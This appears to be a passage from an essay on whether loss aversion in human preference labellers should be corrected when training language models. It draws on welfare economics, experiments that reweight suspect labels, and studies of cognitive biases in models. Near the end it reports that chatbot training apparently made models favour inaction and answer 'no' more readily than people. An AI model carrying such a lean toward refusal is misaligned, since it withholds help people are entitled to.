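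Sugden's main objection is that the "true preference" behind inconsistent choices may not exist. Suppose someone wins a competition and can take either €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. Measured from what they had before, neither option involves a loss, so λ has no effect. If they think of the €100 as already theirs, the gamble is an even chance of gaining €150 or losing €100, and a λ of 2.25 makes it unattractive. Sugden argues that neither view is the correct one. Expected utility theory requires the person's choices to be consistent, but many sets of choices are consistent, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them. A person could reasonably reply that they have no firm preference and see no need to reconsider.

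Which biases to remove depends on the theory. Sugden points out that Bleichrodt and colleagues treat the curvature of a person's value function as a genuine attitude to outcomes. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, however, much of that curvature is diminishing sensitivity around a reference point, which would be as much a bias as loss aversion.

Sugden therefore prefers to call the correction regularisation. An official chooses a theory of how people behave, a standard of consistency, and a rule for getting from one to the other, and takes responsibility for all three. An AI developer is in much the same position, because training a model requires one score per answer, while a labeller can judge each comparison separately. Setting λ to 1 would then be a policy for the developer to defend, not a discovery about what labellers really want.

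### When a loss really hurts more

Removing loss aversion would be a mistake if losses really do hurt people more than equal gains please them. Economists disagree about whether they do. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) show that the welfare effects of a policy can depend on whether the influence of a reference point is a bias or a preference that deserves respect, and they treat this as a judgement to state openly. In a 2021 version of the paper, they found that policies which lower people's reference points generally make them better off, if nothing else counts against the policy, which would imply that a chatbot company could improve its users' welfare by lowering their expectations.

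Another approach is to ask how people feel after a choice. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has when someone chooses, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. In one example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. The patient forgets the shock each time and so has no preference between the toasters.

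They suggest that loss aversion can create a similar gap in ordinary people. A person who judges an outcome by the change it brings focuses on the moment of gaining or giving something up and neglects the longer period of living with the result. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) add that people underestimate how well they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are focusing on. A side-by-side comparison directs a labeller's attention to the differences between two answers.

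Whether a patient feels the loss depends on the labeller's reference point. If the labeller marked the bolder reply down because the other reply on the screen contained an extra warning, the patient won't feel that loss, because they never saw the other reply. If the reference point was what people expect from a medical chatbot, the patient may share that expectation and be disappointed. Physical harm from bad advice doesn't depend on a reference point, and a neutral labeller's score for caution should already include that danger.

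A developer could try to measure patients' experience by asking them some days later how they fared, but memory is also biased. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment with 682 patients who had a colonoscopy. Doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of the patients, chosen at random. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what came before. This half remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other half did, although it had contained more discomfort. A model trained on remembered satisfaction might learn to end its answers on a pleasant note.

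Kahneman and colleagues deny that such findings justify paternalism. They say only that its opponents can't assume people know what is good for them, and that better arguments against it are the value of freedom and the risk that those with power will abuse it. Both arguments apply to a company that adjusts its labels without telling anyone. If the company published the λ it assumed, outsiders could at least object.

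### Training without a true preference

In the 2009 paper *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel avoid the question of what people really want. They count option x as better than option y only if people never choose y when x is available. This criterion never overrules a choice, which *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents as its advantage because it needs no untestable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. Bernheim and Rangel also prove, under weak assumptions, that the resulting ranking contains no cycles. This matters for training because no set of scores can fit a cycle.

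Labellers are too noisy for "never", but a developer could require a majority under each reference point. An answer that adds detail without losing accuracy would pass, since loss-averse labellers prefer it 73% of the time from one reference point and 90% from the other. The medical replies would not pass, because labellers prefer the bolder reply 97% of the time from one reference point but only 44% from the other. Without a ranking for that pair, the model in the example would keep writing each reply half the time. The rule gives no ranking for the trade-offs on which loss aversion matters most, and requiring only a majority also removes the guarantee against cycles.

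Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that alignment should not target preferences in any form. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that some values may have no common scale. They propose that developers align a system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. For the medical replies, developers would then ask how a good medical assistant should answer, and treat labellers' choices as one source of evidence. Nobody would have to decide whether λ is a bias. But negotiators can be loss-averse too, and might take current medical practice as their reference point and count any change from it as a loss.

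### Collecting different labels

Bleichrodt and colleagues would prefer to talk with people and ask them to reconsider choices that conflict, and they offer their correction only for when there isn't time. A developer could run the test described earlier, which swaps the current version and the replacement, and discuss with labellers the cases in which their choice flips. Each pair needs two judgements and perhaps a conversation, so this suits a sample better than a whole dataset. The sample would show how many labellers regard their own loss aversion as a mistake, which could guide how the developer treats all the other labels.

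Simpler changes to the task also help, though each solves only part of the problem. Hiding which answer comes from the current model removes one likely reference point. Having labellers rate each answer alone removes another, but they can still judge it against what they expect. Asking separate questions about helpfulness and caution would stop a shortfall in one from affecting the whole comparison, but someone would then have to decide how much each quality counts. If the developer decides, the data will no longer show how labellers weigh the two.

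No version of the task is neutral. In the experiments with simulated vehicles, even rewording the question changed people's choices. An interviewer who treats consistency as correct may also push labellers towards it, so questions can introduce paternalism as easily as a formula can.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

A language model could look for biased labels instead. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had one estimate the probability, D, that bias explains a labeller's choice. They then gave each label its own choice sharpness:

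b = σ( k × (θ − D) )

In the reward model's loss, b multiplies the reward difference for that label, so a label with a low b has little influence. At the paper's main settings, with k at 30 and θ at 0.40, b falls from 0.95 when D is 0.3 to 0.05 when D is 0.5, so the formula nearly eliminates the influence of suspect labels.

Horter and colleagues built their labels from test questions instead of collecting them from people. Most of the questions came from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which tests language models for 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, and for each remaining question they treated the least biased option as the right answer and the most biased option as the wrong one. In the main experiment, every question had three labels favouring the wrong answer and one favouring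 the right one. They fitted a reward model to these labels, used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, and tested the trained model on 2,900 other questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Wrong labels for each right one | b fixed at 1 | b adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

The untrained model scored 42.4%. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B, the method raised accuracy from 45.8% to 60.0%. The adjusted training did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

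The wrong answer's three-to-one majority helps explain the 1.8%. If b is the same for every label, that majority gives the wrong answer the higher reward whatever the value of b, and training amplifies the difference. Horter and colleagues got similarly poor results with b fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and with random values. The right answer can get the higher reward only if its label has a b more than three times that of each wrong label. They therefore estimated bias from the chosen answer as well as the question. When they used the question alone, right and wrong labels lost influence together and the improvement vanished.

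The improvement appears to come from replacing the labels with the judge's output. In the experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the labels contained no information about which answer was right, yet the trained model reached 82.7%. The judge, another version of Mistral-7B, identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with training on the judge's output alone.

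The judge also had help that would not be available in real labelling. For each kind of bias, the researchers used 20 questions with known answers to check whether the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores if it was. They also used known answers to choose k and θ. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias for which the judge was right over 85% of the time. On the four for which it was close to guessing, accuracy rose by one point at most.

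Loss aversion is one of the 29 biases in these questions, but the way Malberg and colleagues test for it is flawed. They offer a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with an even chance of losing that amount or winning more than twice as much, and count a consistent preference for the sure gain as loss aversion. But the gamble has the higher average payoff only if the possible win is more than three times the sure gain. An even chance of winning $250 or losing $100 is worth $75 on average, so someone who prefers a sure $100 may just be choosing the higher average payoff. Even when the gamble has the higher average payoff, an ordinary dislike of risk could explain refusing it. Horter and colleagues also tested their method on BRU, a set of 205 questions about eight other biases. Their trained model answered 49.2% correctly, compared with 9% to 10% for the baselines, but only 21 of the BRU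 questions were in the test.

There is no answer key for a pair like the medical replies, and a judge that sees a single choice can't tell loss aversion from a considered preference for caution. If the judge gave every vote for caution a D of 0.5 and every vote for boldness a D of 0.3, the bolder reply would get the higher reward unless cautious votes outnumbered bold ones by more than 20 to 1. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. No such experiments exist yet for loss aversion in labels on text.

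### Loss aversion in trained models

If labellers pass their biases on, the biases should appear in the models. Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases they tested for in at least some of 20 models. This does not show where the biases came from, and the tests for loss aversion are weak. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), a study of nine biases, counts a model as loss-averse if it rejects a gamble with a positive average payoff because of the possible loss, but a model that dislikes all risk would do the same.

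A model's choices may not follow any theory of human choice. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, choose between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. After each choice, they paired the gamble it preferred with a new one, for about 3,000 choices in all. They mapped the model's preferences by how often it kept each gamble, and the map matched neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory. They compared them by eye and used fixed parameters for prospect theory, so other parameters might have fitted better. No gamble involved a loss, so the experiment has no bearing on λ.

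Zhu and colleagues also found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to its risk preference. Adding this direction to the activations made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model choose them less often, without retraining or new labels. A developer could therefore change a model's risk preference without first settling whether the labellers were biased.

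Research suggests that models' biases come from several stages of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 32 biases, including loss aversion, and concluded that models acquire biases mainly from the text they learn from first, and that later training modifies them. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itay Itzhak and colleagues had found that three biases were stronger in models trained to follow instructions. One was the certainty effect, a pull towards sure outcomes that prospect theory attributes to probability weighting, but loss aversion was not among them. Preference labellers can't have caused the effect in one of the affected models, Flan-T5, because it was trained on worked examples of standard language tasks, without any preference labels.

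Later training can also give models biases that people lack. In a 2025 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared how language models and people responded to moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a tendency people did not show. Comparisons of models with and without later training suggested that both biases came from training the models to be chatbots.

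Loss aversion in a model is poor evidence that its labellers were loss-averse. The model may have learned the pattern from text in which people describe their fear of losses, or from the many published accounts of prospect theory. Labellers with no loss aversion could also have taught it to be careful with money because they thought that was good advice. Nor does a model's normal behaviour in a test with gambles show that its labellers weren't loss-averse. Such labellers would teach a model to avoid answers that give up one quality for another, and a test with gambles might not detect this.
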